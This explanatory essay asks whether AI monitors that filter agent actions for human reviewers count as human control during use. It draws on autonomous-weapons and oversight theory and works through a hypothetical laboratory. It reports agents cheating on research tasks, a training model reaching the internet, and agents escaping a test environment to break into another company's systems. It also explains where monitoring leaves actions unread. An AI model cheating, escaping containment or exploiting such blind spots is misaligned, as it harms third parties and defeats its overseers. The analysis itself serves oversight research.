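# Does monitoring by trusted AI models count as human control during use?

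## How AI monitors and human reviewers share the work of supervision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many actions, such as running code or setting up experiments, without asking a person at each step. An organisation's staff can review the actions of a handful of agents but not hundreds, so organisations that run many agents commonly give most of the reviewing to another AI model, the monitor, which scores how suspicious or harmful each action looks. People then read only the small share with the worst scores. The idea comes from research on keeping AI systems safe without assuming that they are well-intentioned. It is not obvious whether people in this arrangement control the agents while they run, or through choices made before starting them.

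When an agent takes an action, such as editing a file or starting a training run, the monitor reads it, usually with some of what led up to it, and returns a score. If the score is above a threshold set by the operators, the system flags the action and escalates it to a person, who can approve it, reverse it or stop the agent. Actions below the threshold go through, and ordinarily nobody looks at them. The reviewer can block an action only if the monitor reads it before it takes effect. After that, the reviewer can only undo whatever is reversible.

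Operators usually choose a trusted model as the monitor, meaning one they judge safe to rely on. It is often weaker than the agent it watches, because operators reason that a less capable model is less able to work against them. They can measure its performance by its recall, the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an action tends to raise both. Review capacity, the number of actions that people can read properly in a given period, limits how far an organisation can lower the threshold. A laboratory with few reviewers therefore has to set it high, however dangerous it thinks its agents are.

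### Why people cannot read everything

AI research agents can produce more work than people can review. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known faults of AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and five worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents produced 1,601 methods. Inspecting them by repeating the training would take about 800 hours of computing, plus time to think about the results, and Chen and colleagues accept that no person could do this. Human time is also more expensive, since an agent cost about $4 an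 hour to run, while the human researchers hired for comparison earned $150 an hour.

The ratio looks no better in a related experiment. Anthropic ran nine research agents side by side and got 800 hours of research from them in five days, or 160 hours a day. If reading the work took as long as doing it, twenty people would have to read full-time to keep up with the agents.

Chen and colleagues instead put AI models at the checkpoints. Before any training could start, a monitor read the code and approved it only if it followed three rules: no training data copied from the agent or another leading model, no use of the test material, and no larger model to generate data. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Any edit to the code required a new approval, and the scoring program refused any method without one. After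 the runs, another AI scan checked the complete record of each agent's work, and a model then read in full whatever the scan had flagged. It confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%.

People wrote the rules, chose the tests and could read the papers that the agents had to write for them, but no step waited for a person. The monitor that approved the code was the same model as the agents, not a weaker trusted model. This may be reasonable for a contained experiment on small models, because fixed tests settled whether a method worked, but much research has no such tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that research on making AI systems safe includes important tasks that are hard to supervise, and that its results could look compelling while containing critical errors that both people and agents miss. Hiring more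 reviewers would not solve this problem, because an action counts towards review capacity only if the person reading it is able to judge it.

Companies already use this kind of supervision in their ordinary work. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff, and many of those conversations came from employees deliberately testing the system. None of the real conversations reached the highest severity level. On these figures, staff received at most about one record in ten thousand through moderate-severity alerts, and the checks came after the agent had acted.

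OpenAI has since put more machinery between the agents and the staff. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes them, simple classifiers first screen a model's internal activity and accept some false alarms in order to miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If something looks wrong, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened, and it can run code of its own to do so. The system also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers let through, in case they missed something. That sample goes to the AI reviewer, so it tests one automated layer by means of another. (Some of the most sensitive traffic skips the classifiers and goes to the reviewer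 directly.)

Human reviewers can get a chance to act in time. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. The reviewer clearly had some control over the run, but was looking at that run and no other because a model had picked it out.

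### Control by design and control in use

The most useful vocabulary for this problem comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Since 2014, diplomats at the United Nations have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and many of them have come to ask what would count as human control. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) is an independent group of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former military personnel that the German foreign ministry funded to assist those talks.

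Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) describes the panel's distinction between control by design and control in use, which Marcel Dickow presented in Geneva. Control by design consists of technical features, built into the machine beforehand, that make human control possible. The standard example is an interface. Control in use consists of what people do and the procedures they follow while the system operates. Both require situational understanding, which means that a person grasps the state of the weapon and its surroundings, and intervention, which means that a person can take back control.

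In a statement of 2019 iPRAW filled in the details. An operator has to follow the surroundings because they change: civilians may enter the area, or a combatant may surrender. The operator has to follow the machine itself in order to notice a malfunction or a hack before it does catastrophic harm. Nobody needs to understand the software line by line, though the design must let the operator see why the system produced a particular outcome. The panel also allows for authority that several people share, which suits a laboratory where one team sets the threshold and another reads the flags. Carried over to monitored agents, the scheme looks roughly like this:

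| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| Situational understanding | Records and screens that show a reviewer what an agent did and why the action drew a flag | Staff know what the agents are doing now, and whether the monitor is working |
| Intervention | A halt switch, and a way to undo an action | Staff look at the case and then halt the agent, reverse the action or let it stand |

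Boxed autonomy, as Anja Dahlmann called it at the same Geneva event, is at the bottom of the panel's scale. People gather the information and set the safeguards in advance, and the machine works within limits of time and space. If it detects a fault, it follows a prewritten routine. No one has an immediate picture of the situation. iPRAW accepts that these limits can help a commander contain bad effects, but denies that they make the machine more predictable.

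Opinions differ on how much human control can come from design. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) classifies control by design as indirect control, as opposed to the direct control of someone who drives a vehicle or can override it. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars, took a stricter view in a statement that Peter Asaro delivered in 2019. ICRAC welcomed the distinction but held that ultimate responsibility for using force lies in the specific context of its use. On this view, design should make a weapon incapable of operating without human control, but it cannot replace the operator's control.

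iPRAW gives an example that shows why the choice between the two kinds cannot be made by looking at the machine alone. Imagine two weapons that both select and engage targets without human intervention. One intercepts incoming munitions. The other does this too, but also fires back at the place they came from. For the interception, the panel thinks that design together with continued supervision could provide meaningful human control, that is, involvement substantial enough to guide the system and keep people responsible for it (philosophers divide this demand into two conditions, tracking and tracing). The counterattack is another matter. Someone has to understand the particular situation at the source of the fire, and make a legal judgement about it, before the weapon shoots. The function is the same in both cases and the control required is not, because a shell in the air and a place on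 the ground where people may be living raise different questions.

The same holds for agents. Deleting a file is a single function, whether the file contains an agent's own scratch notes or the only copy of a colleague's data. A monitor with a fixed threshold might be enough control for the notes. In the panel's account, even the interceptor does not rely on design alone, because someone continues to supervise it after activation.

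Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), in *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a case close to that of monitored AI agents, in which the human supervisor sees only a selection of the information. Armed forces collect more sensor data than anyone can absorb, so they filter it with software, and the operator becomes a supervisor of what the software has prepared. If such filters shape what the operator sees, and people cannot control the filters, Dahlmann and Dickow doubt that a significant level of control remains, or that anyone in the field can make decisions for which they could be held accountable.

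A monitor with a threshold is this kind of filter. Choosing the model and setting the threshold are part of design. Reading a flagged action and stopping the agent may well count as control in use for that action. But the reviewer has situational understanding only of flagged actions, and for the rest has at best a belief that the monitor works. It is therefore unclear which kind of control remains when a machine's scores determine what people see. The doubt that Dahlmann and Dickow raise applies only where people cannot control the filter, and an organisation can give them that control.

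### A laboratory with 100,000 actions a day

Suppose a laboratory's research agents take 100,000 actions a day and its staff can properly review 200 of them, or one in 500. At two minutes an action, reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 hours a day, the work of over 400 people. The laboratory therefore has a trusted model score every action. It could organise the rest of the supervision in either of two ways.

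In the fixed version, the laboratory chose the monitor and the threshold before launch, and set the threshold where it expected about 200 flags a day. Staff read only the flagged actions. They can judge each one as carefully as they like, but their job does not include changing the threshold or stopping the agents altogether. If the agents pick up a harmful habit that the monitor scores as harmless, no example of it will reach the staff, who could review 200 cases a day for a year without learning that it exists.

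The revised version keeps the agents, the monitor and the 200 reviews. Staff use 150 reviews on flagged actions and 50 on actions drawn at random from the rest. The laboratory also plants known harmful examples during operation to measure whether the monitor and the reviewers catch them. Staff can change the threshold or halt the agents based on what they find. These changes add revisability, meaning that people inspect how the system behaves in operation and can change its rules as a result.

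People review 200 actions in both versions, but the monitor's scores select all 200 in the fixed version and only 150 in the revised one. With 50 fewer reviews for the actions the monitor rates most suspicious, the laboratory has to raise the threshold somewhat or let flags pile up. The random sample covers only about one unflagged action in 2,000, so it could miss a rare kind of harm for a long time. How many harmful actions reach a person in either version depends on the monitor's recall and false alarm rate.

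## What human control during use requires

Judging whether either version of the laboratory is under human control requires a standard of control. Several standards come from the debate on autonomous weapons, and researchers who study human oversight of AI have since proposed others. The standards overlap a good deal, but they differ on whether humans control the 99,800 actions a day that nobody in the laboratory reads.

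### The demand for meaningful human control

According to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the non-governmental organisation Article 36 was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", in a 2013 report on British policy. By May 2014 it was a major theme of the talks at the United Nations but still had no agreed definition, and Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become an empty platitude. They traced the demand for such control to several worries. An autonomous weapon may hit a wrong target that no person chose, leaving nobody accountable. Some decisions, such as weighing likely civilian deaths against a military advantage, are moral judgements, and people arguably ought to make them even if a machine could do so lawfully. A faulty weapon might also attack many targets by mistake.

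Supporters of the phrase disagree about what it adds to existing law. Some regard it as a principle for making sure weapons comply with the laws of war. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon that complied with all those laws would still be illegal if people did not control it. The same question applies to the laboratory. If its agents never did any harm, someone who values control only for safety would have little to object to, but someone who thinks people should answer for what the agents do would still want to know who was in charge.

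Horowitz and Scharre propose a standard with three parts. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that effective control is possible.

A person can meet this standard while relying on machines for information. A fighter pilot may fire at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range using only sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile, yet Horowitz and Scharre count the pilot as being in control. A reviewer who reads an action because a monitor flagged it is in much the same position. The comparison fails for unflagged actions, because the pilot decides to fire, while the only conscious decision behind an unflagged action is to run these agents with this monitor.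 How well informed that decision is depends on how well someone has tested the monitor.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for the United Nations talks, start from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable, and that it is not enough for a person to press a "fire" button when a computer gives the signal, without clear awareness of what is going on. They then set out what control over any technology involves. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the outcome they seek, the technology and the context. A person must start the process while that information is still relevant, and there must be a way to intervene in time. People must also be accountable for what they did or failed to do.

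Roff and Moyes's account of intervention is most relevant to monitored agents. When a system works faster than any person can, they allow that timely intervention may come from "another system, process, or human". "Timely" can mean picoseconds or days, depending on the technology and the harm it could do. A monitor that blocks an action before it takes effect could therefore provide the intervention. But it could not provide all of the control, because Roff and Moyes also think that human action seems necessary and that, if nobody intervenes, the people who could have done so should be identifiable. They spread control over the time before, during and after use, and accept that where to draw the line for weapons is a political decision.

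Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and co-founder of ICRAC, sets a stricter standard in *Guidelines for the Human Control of Weapons Systems* (2018). He writes that a commander or operator must know the full context of the target area when starting a specific attack, and must be able to notice and react to changes since the planning. The operator must think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm, and must be able to suspend or abort it quickly. A reviewer with two minutes, a good record of the case and the power to block the action might meet these conditions for a flagged action, but nobody meets them for an unflagged one, because an operator cannot satisfy them in bulk or in advance.

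*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, takes a more practical approach. The report, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts the means of control into three groups. Armed forces can limit the weapon itself by restricting its targets, the area and duration of its operation, and what it does when something fails. They can control the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out of it. They can also have people supervise the weapon and step in. The right combination depends on the circumstances. A judge should therefore consider more than the laboratory's 200 reviews. If its agents work on copies of the data and have no internet access, the laboratory might need less supervision than one whose agents can alter the originals.

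### Tracking and tracing

These lists name things that people and machines should have, but give little theory of why those things amount to control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are morally responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in danger in the street may recognise a strong reason to help and still be unable to go outside, so the process does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else has put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both conditions to it.

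They call the condition about reasons tracking. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They spell out "responds" with a device from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, the counterfactual: had the reason been different, the behaviour would have been different too. For the laboratory, tracking comes to a pair of conditionals, where "the arrangement" means the agents, the monitor and the staff together:

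- If an action were one that the relevant people had strong reason to stop, the arrangement would stop it.
- If an action were not of that kind, the arrangement would let it go ahead.

Tracking is partly a demand for high recall and a low false alarm rate, but it also extends to circumstances that have not come up yet. Operators measure those rates on actions that have occurred or that testers have made up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the difference with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave excellent results by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A monitor that had learned to score some superficial feature of harmful actions would likewise do well in testing and fail when the work changed.

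The condition covers changes in people's reasons as well as changes in the world. Suppose the laboratory's agents often delete old data, and staff learn that a colleague's backup has failed, so some of these files are now the only copies. This gives staff a new reason to stop certain deletions. In the fixed version, the monitor keeps scoring deletions as before. In the revised version, staff can lower the threshold, which helps if the monitor already gives such deletions moderate suspicion scores. If it scores them as harmless, a lower threshold will mostly produce false alarms, and staff would have to halt the agents or give the monitor new instructions.

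Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may work with probabilities, and that people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. They add that designers can improve tracking by simplifying the system's surroundings. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control on a road with separate lanes. The requirement that a system track reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" is harder for the laboratory to meet. In the fixed version nobody looks at unflagged actions, so even if the monitor does track the staff's reasons, the staff cannot show this from what happens in operation.

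The other condition, tracing, requires that what an autonomous system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash but is still responsible for it, because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

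The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for using it, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Everyone behaves reasonably, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The same split could easily occur in a laboratory. The engineers who chose the monitor know what it tends to miss but assume that the reviewers will deal with it, while the reviewers feel responsible for the agents but assume that the monitor misses very little. Making a reviewer formally responsible would not help, because that reviewer would still overestimate the monitor.

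Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to be present when the system acts. They argue that control in the morally relevant sense can pass through machines and across long stretches of time. Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insist instead that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that following the official procedure before launch is not enough. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon would have to judge, among several other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place and how easily an enemy could tamper with it, and may not be able to do so. Users also have a duty to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible.

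Choices that people made before launch count towards human control more readily under tracking and tracing than under any of the other standards. A judge who applied only these two conditions could find that the fixed version of the laboratory was under human control if the monitor was good enough and somebody understood it and answered for it. But the judge could conclude little from this about whether the laboratory behaved well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The attack is unlawful even though the weapon is under the commander's control.

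### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking says that a system should respond to human reasons, but it leaves open whose. They might be those of operators, designers, legislators or society at large. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) makes the question more manageable by arranging reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the behaviour they explain, such as a driver's intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more complex and further from the behaviour, such as the driver's plan to get home safely. The norms that a society expresses in its traffic laws are more distal still. A single action, such as turning the wheel, can respond to reasons at every point on the scale.

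A fatal accident in 2016 shows that a system can respond to a person's proximal reasons but not to their more general plans. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the road. The sensors failed to recognise the lorry, the car ran into it, and the driver died. Judged by proximal reasons, the car was under control, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked, and turned if the driver had steered. But the driver also planned to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that plan. It detected neither the lorry nor the fact that the driver was in no position to take over. If it had detected that the driver could not take over, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

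The same gap could exist in the laboratory. When a reviewer blocks a flagged action, the agent stops, just as the Tesla would have braked. This shows only that the arrangement responds to the reviewer, not that it serves the laboratory's more distal reason for employing reviewers, which is to get useful research without serious damage. For almost every action, the laboratory depends on the monitor to serve that purpose.

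Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control. Better automation can increase control if it makes a system respond to more of the relevant reasons. This supports the case for an AI monitor, since a model that reads all 100,000 actions might serve the laboratory's purposes better than people who read 200. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a rule by which a car follows a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, a man named John tries to accelerate away from the scene of an accident, and the car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and instructs him to get out and help. They do not advocate such cars, and they say that a different policy could give priority to the driver. Still, John's car tracks human reasons very well, and John is not in control of it. Similarly, an arrangement that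 overruled a reviewer for the sake of the laboratory's policy could track human reasons well without the reviewer being in control.

Another difficulty is what counts as a reason. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) cites the philosopher Veluwenkamp for a distinction between motivating reasons, which move a person to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of doing something. Someone who takes an umbrella because they mistakenly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp objects that writers on tracking tend to speak of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons, although the theory needs normative ones. An addict acts on a motivating reason, the craving, but lacks control because better reasons have no effect.

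If that is right, a monitor that did exactly what the staff wanted might still fail to track the right reasons, because the staff could want the wrong thing. But this repair creates a new problem, because on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everybody. If a deletion would destroy a year's work, the engineer, the reviewer and the director all have the same reason to prevent it, so we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible. The most plausible solution is to use tracing alone to decide who answers for the outcome. The laboratory therefore cannot identify anyone as being in control just because its monitor performs well, however closely the monitor fits the right reasons.

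Kozlovski adds that reasons do not always single out one best action. For example, an agent's training run may look odd after four days, and staff who know all the facts might find neither halting it nor letting it finish clearly better. A threshold will still settle the matter, but it is hard to see how the result tracks anybody's reasons, except that a person once chose the threshold.

### The person who oversees

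In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operations or effects. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person would need to meet to do that.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference, for instance by stopping the system or undoing a decision. A stop button that does not work does not provide causal power, and neither does a workplace that routinely ignores the person's decisions. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. Self-control means that the person can decide on an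 action and carry it out. Someone very short of sleep may lack it, and so may an otherwise attentive person whose job is too uneventful for anyone to stay focused. Fitting intentions mean that the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting interest that gets in the way.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This view is close to tracing, which also rests on an account of responsibility. But tracing can end with a designer who left the project a year ago, while an overseer has to be able to do something about the risk. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the context.

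The results of *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight that involved a drone crash, fit this account. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not establish how much anyone knew or could have prevented, but they suggest that giving an overseer no real options also weakens the sense of responsibility on which tracing depends.

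For a reviewer in the laboratory, epistemic access is the most doubtful of the four. Sterz and colleagues say that preselecting outputs can improve it. In their example, a tool sets aside the job applicants whom an AI system has obviously assessed fairly, leaving the overseer far fewer cases to study. A monitor can help in the same way. Reading everything is an unattractive alternative. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the system was strong or weak, or concentrating on borderline cases.

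Preselection improves the overseer's access to the cases that are left but removes access to the others. Dahlmann and Dickow raised a similar doubt about military filters. The hiring tool helps only if the assessments it sets aside are fair, and the overseer cannot learn whether they are by studying the rest. The random reviews in the revised version of the laboratory restore a small part of the access that the monitor removes.

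### Where technology fits among the overseers

A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany brought together specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law to work on a common framework. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes oversight as people monitoring a system and intervening, typically while it runs. The report keeps the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, a lawyer who contributed to it, notes that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples.

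The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the task, which an AI system carries out with or without human users, from the oversight of that task. Oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns it to particular people and trains them. These people watch the system, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and check the effect of any intervention. To do this, they need relevant information that they can notice and interpret, the authority and skill to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available.

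The framework divides oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people stop, change or override single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient. Systemic oversight deals with patterns over days or weeks. For example, a designer might notice that the system's performance is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. One person can work in more than one layer, and anyone who finds a risk they cannot handle can pass it to another layer.

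In the laboratory, reviewing flagged actions is real-time oversight if each action waits for the reviewer. The fixed version has hardly any systemic oversight after launch. In the revised version, the random sample and the planted tests provide the information needed for systemic oversight, and the power to change the threshold provides a way to intervene. Gaube and colleagues would count that as oversight in its own right. Sterz and colleagues are less clear. They include adjusting a system's parameters among the ways an overseer can influence it, but they treat monitoring its performance and making engineering decisions as additional duties outside oversight.

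Gaube and colleagues allow for technology in the oversight layer, such as a warning system that alerts people when some measure is out of bounds, but they label only the technology optional, not the people. An AI monitor would presumably count as technology that supports human overseers, but the framework doesn't limit how much of the monitoring it may do. In their radiology example, software flags potential misdiagnoses and a senior radiologist audits decisions. The laboratory's monitor reads far more than its staff do. At some point "support" is no longer an accurate description, and that point seems to depend less on how many actions the monitor reads than on what the staff can learn about the actions they don't read and what they can do about them.

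Gaube and colleagues think the real-time oversight their framework mainly covers may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. Such systems might also need containment, with guardrails in place before deployment, which would move part of the burden back to control by design. They also warn that badly arranged oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it, and so create an illusion of control.

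### Where the standards disagree

There is no settled list of conditions for human control during use. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent account of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records it examined and tracking in 12.

For the laboratory, the sharpest disagreement is about an action that the monitor scores as harmless and nobody reads. Under Sharkey's conditions, that action is outside human control, however good the monitor is. Under tracking and tracing, it can be under human control even if the person in control is not at work at the time. The oversight researchers fall between these positions because they require a person to have knowledge and power at the time, though not necessarily for each action. The standards differ partly because Sharkey was writing about attacks that may kill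 people, and few of the agents' 100,000 actions are remotely comparable. A judge could reasonably apply Sharkey's conditions to the few actions that would do grave and irreversible harm, and a more lenient standard to the rest.

None of these works discusses the laboratory's arrangement, so the last column of the table gives the answer each standard appears to imply.

| Standard | What a monitored deployment would need | Can an unread action be under control? |
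|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Informed, conscious decisions by trained people, and a tested system | Perhaps, if the decision to deploy was well informed |
| Roff and Moyes | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely intervention, and people who are accountable | Yes, if the monitor can intervene and people remain answerable |
| Sharkey | Full awareness, time to deliberate and a means of aborting, for each attack | No |
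| SIPRI and the Red Cross | A suitable mix of limits on the agents, limits on their environment, and supervision | Yes, within tight enough limits |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Behaviour that follows the relevant human reasons, and a person who understands the system and answers for it | Yes, even if that person acted only before launch |
| Sterz and colleagues | An overseer with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions | Only if the overseer knows enough about the risk in unread actions and can reduce it |
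| Gaube and colleagues | Assigned people who monitor and intervene, in several layers, with technology as support | Yes, through the systemic layer, if people watch the overall pattern and can change the system |

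## Finding the decisions that people still make

The standards differ most on actions that nobody reads, and a judge cannot apply any standard without knowing which decisions people in the laboratory make, and when. There are only a few: somebody chose the monitor, wrote its instructions and set the threshold, and reviewers read flagged actions before or after those actions take effect. It is harder to say what kind of control each decision gives.

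### Gates and switches

In 2026 Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a taxonomy that sorts human involvement by what the person causes. It distinguishes a human "in the loop" from one "on the loop", terms people commonly use as if they described distance from the machine. In the taxonomy, a human is in the loop if the process produces nothing without them. A human is on the loop if the process would reach its result anyway but they can prevent, change or override it. A judge who consults a risk score before deciding on parole is in the loop, because there is no decision until the judge makes one. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can stop them is on the loop.

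People can control an AI system at three different times. They can watch it while it acts and intervene at once. They can read logs or audits afterwards and correct what they can. They can also set limits in advance on what it may do, either before it starts or between periods of operation.

Developers who use coding agents seem to have arrived at similar timings without any theory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes four ways they oversee agents: setting limits before handing over a task, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and interrupting, and reviewing the results. Joint planning is hard to place in the taxonomy because it happens in advance, but the developer is also a gate if the agent cannot start until they accept the plan.

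Not everyone in one of these positions is an overseer. Baum and Laux define a human overseer of a process as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor it and intervene if necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They don't specify how much reduction is substantial. An engineer who happens to notice a strange file and shuts down the agent has intervened, but is not an overseer by this definition if they weren't systematically prepared for that role.

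Being a gate does not make someone an overseer either. An overseer stands outside the process and can step in without taking part in every decision, whereas a person who must click "approve" is part of the process. If that person clicks routinely, nobody is overseeing it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, many of them probably by reflex. Anthropic has since made an automated classifier the default judge of such actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then changes from a switch to a gate.

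*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a different classification, based on the oracle machine from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can query an outside source, and here the source is a person. In trivial monitoring, the program always finishes by itself. With a single endpoint action, it sends one query and returns the answer as its result. In involved interaction, it can send many queries and use each answer to decide how to continue. An unflagged action looks like trivial monitoring, and a flagged action held for approval comes close to a single endpoint action. But these classes describe how one run depends on a person, so they do not distinguish the case of an engineer who changes the threshold on Friday because of something found on Thursday. The two versions of the laboratory differ mainly in whether anyone can make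 such a change.

### When a choice made in advance counts

Baum and Laux count a choice as advance control only if people can revisit it while the system is in service. Otherwise, they count it as design. Every machine has designers, so if all their choices counted as human control during use, the distinction between control by design and control in use would disappear. Advance control is the category that might cover the fixed version, since its engineers shaped what the agents can do, but only if people can still revisit those choices during use.

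Taken literally, this test is easy to pass, because a threshold is a number in a settings file that someone at the laboratory can nearly always edit. The test therefore also has to rely on the definition of an overseer, which requires a person who is prepared to look at how the agents behave and able to act on what they see. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which develops advance control into a full theory, adds that revisions must follow from inspection and take effect before the next inspection. If a laboratory could change its threshold but has asked nobody to find out whether it should, it is in practice relying on design.

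It also matters who can make revisions. Baum and Laux use a nested model that separates the provider's period of operation from that of the organisation deploying the system. The rules for Claude Code's classifier show why this distinction matters. Anthropic says these rules are written in ordinary prose, and it updates the built-in ones from one release to the next. An organisation can add its own rules, which individual developers cannot remove, although they can add exceptions that override some of them. The same rule may therefore be advance control for the organisation that wrote it but part of the tool's design for a developer who works under it.

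OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger revision. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run that involved tools. In July 2026, some of its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations with tools for models above a certain capability. The choice of what to monitor passes the test because people did return to it. But they did so after a break-in, and a laboratory would prefer to discover gaps in its monitoring by checking a random sample.

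### The laboratory's decisions, one by one

In the fixed version, the choice of monitor is part of the design, but in the revised version, staff can halt the agents and restart them with a different monitor. It seems more natural to treat this as revising the old system than as creating a new one, because the agents, their work and the people responsible all stay the same.

People can revise the monitor's instructions in the same way and with less effort, but a person may not be the one who writes them. Claude Code can draft entries for its own classifier from a project's files and the commands it recently ran there. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, though they can edit single entries later. The user therefore decides whether the new rules take effect, but how much of the content is their own choice depends on how carefully they read the draft.

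The threshold determines which actions a person will see, so it affects the reviewers more directly than any other decision made in advance. In the revised version, staff can change it when results from the random sample or the planted tests justify it.

When the system holds a flagged action until a reviewer approves it, the reviewer is a gate for that action. If the system instead releases the action after ten minutes without an answer, the reviewer is only a switch, because the action goes ahead unless they stop it. OpenAI's procedure for its most serious alerts falls between the two. The activity continues while staff investigate, so they are a switch, but they are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

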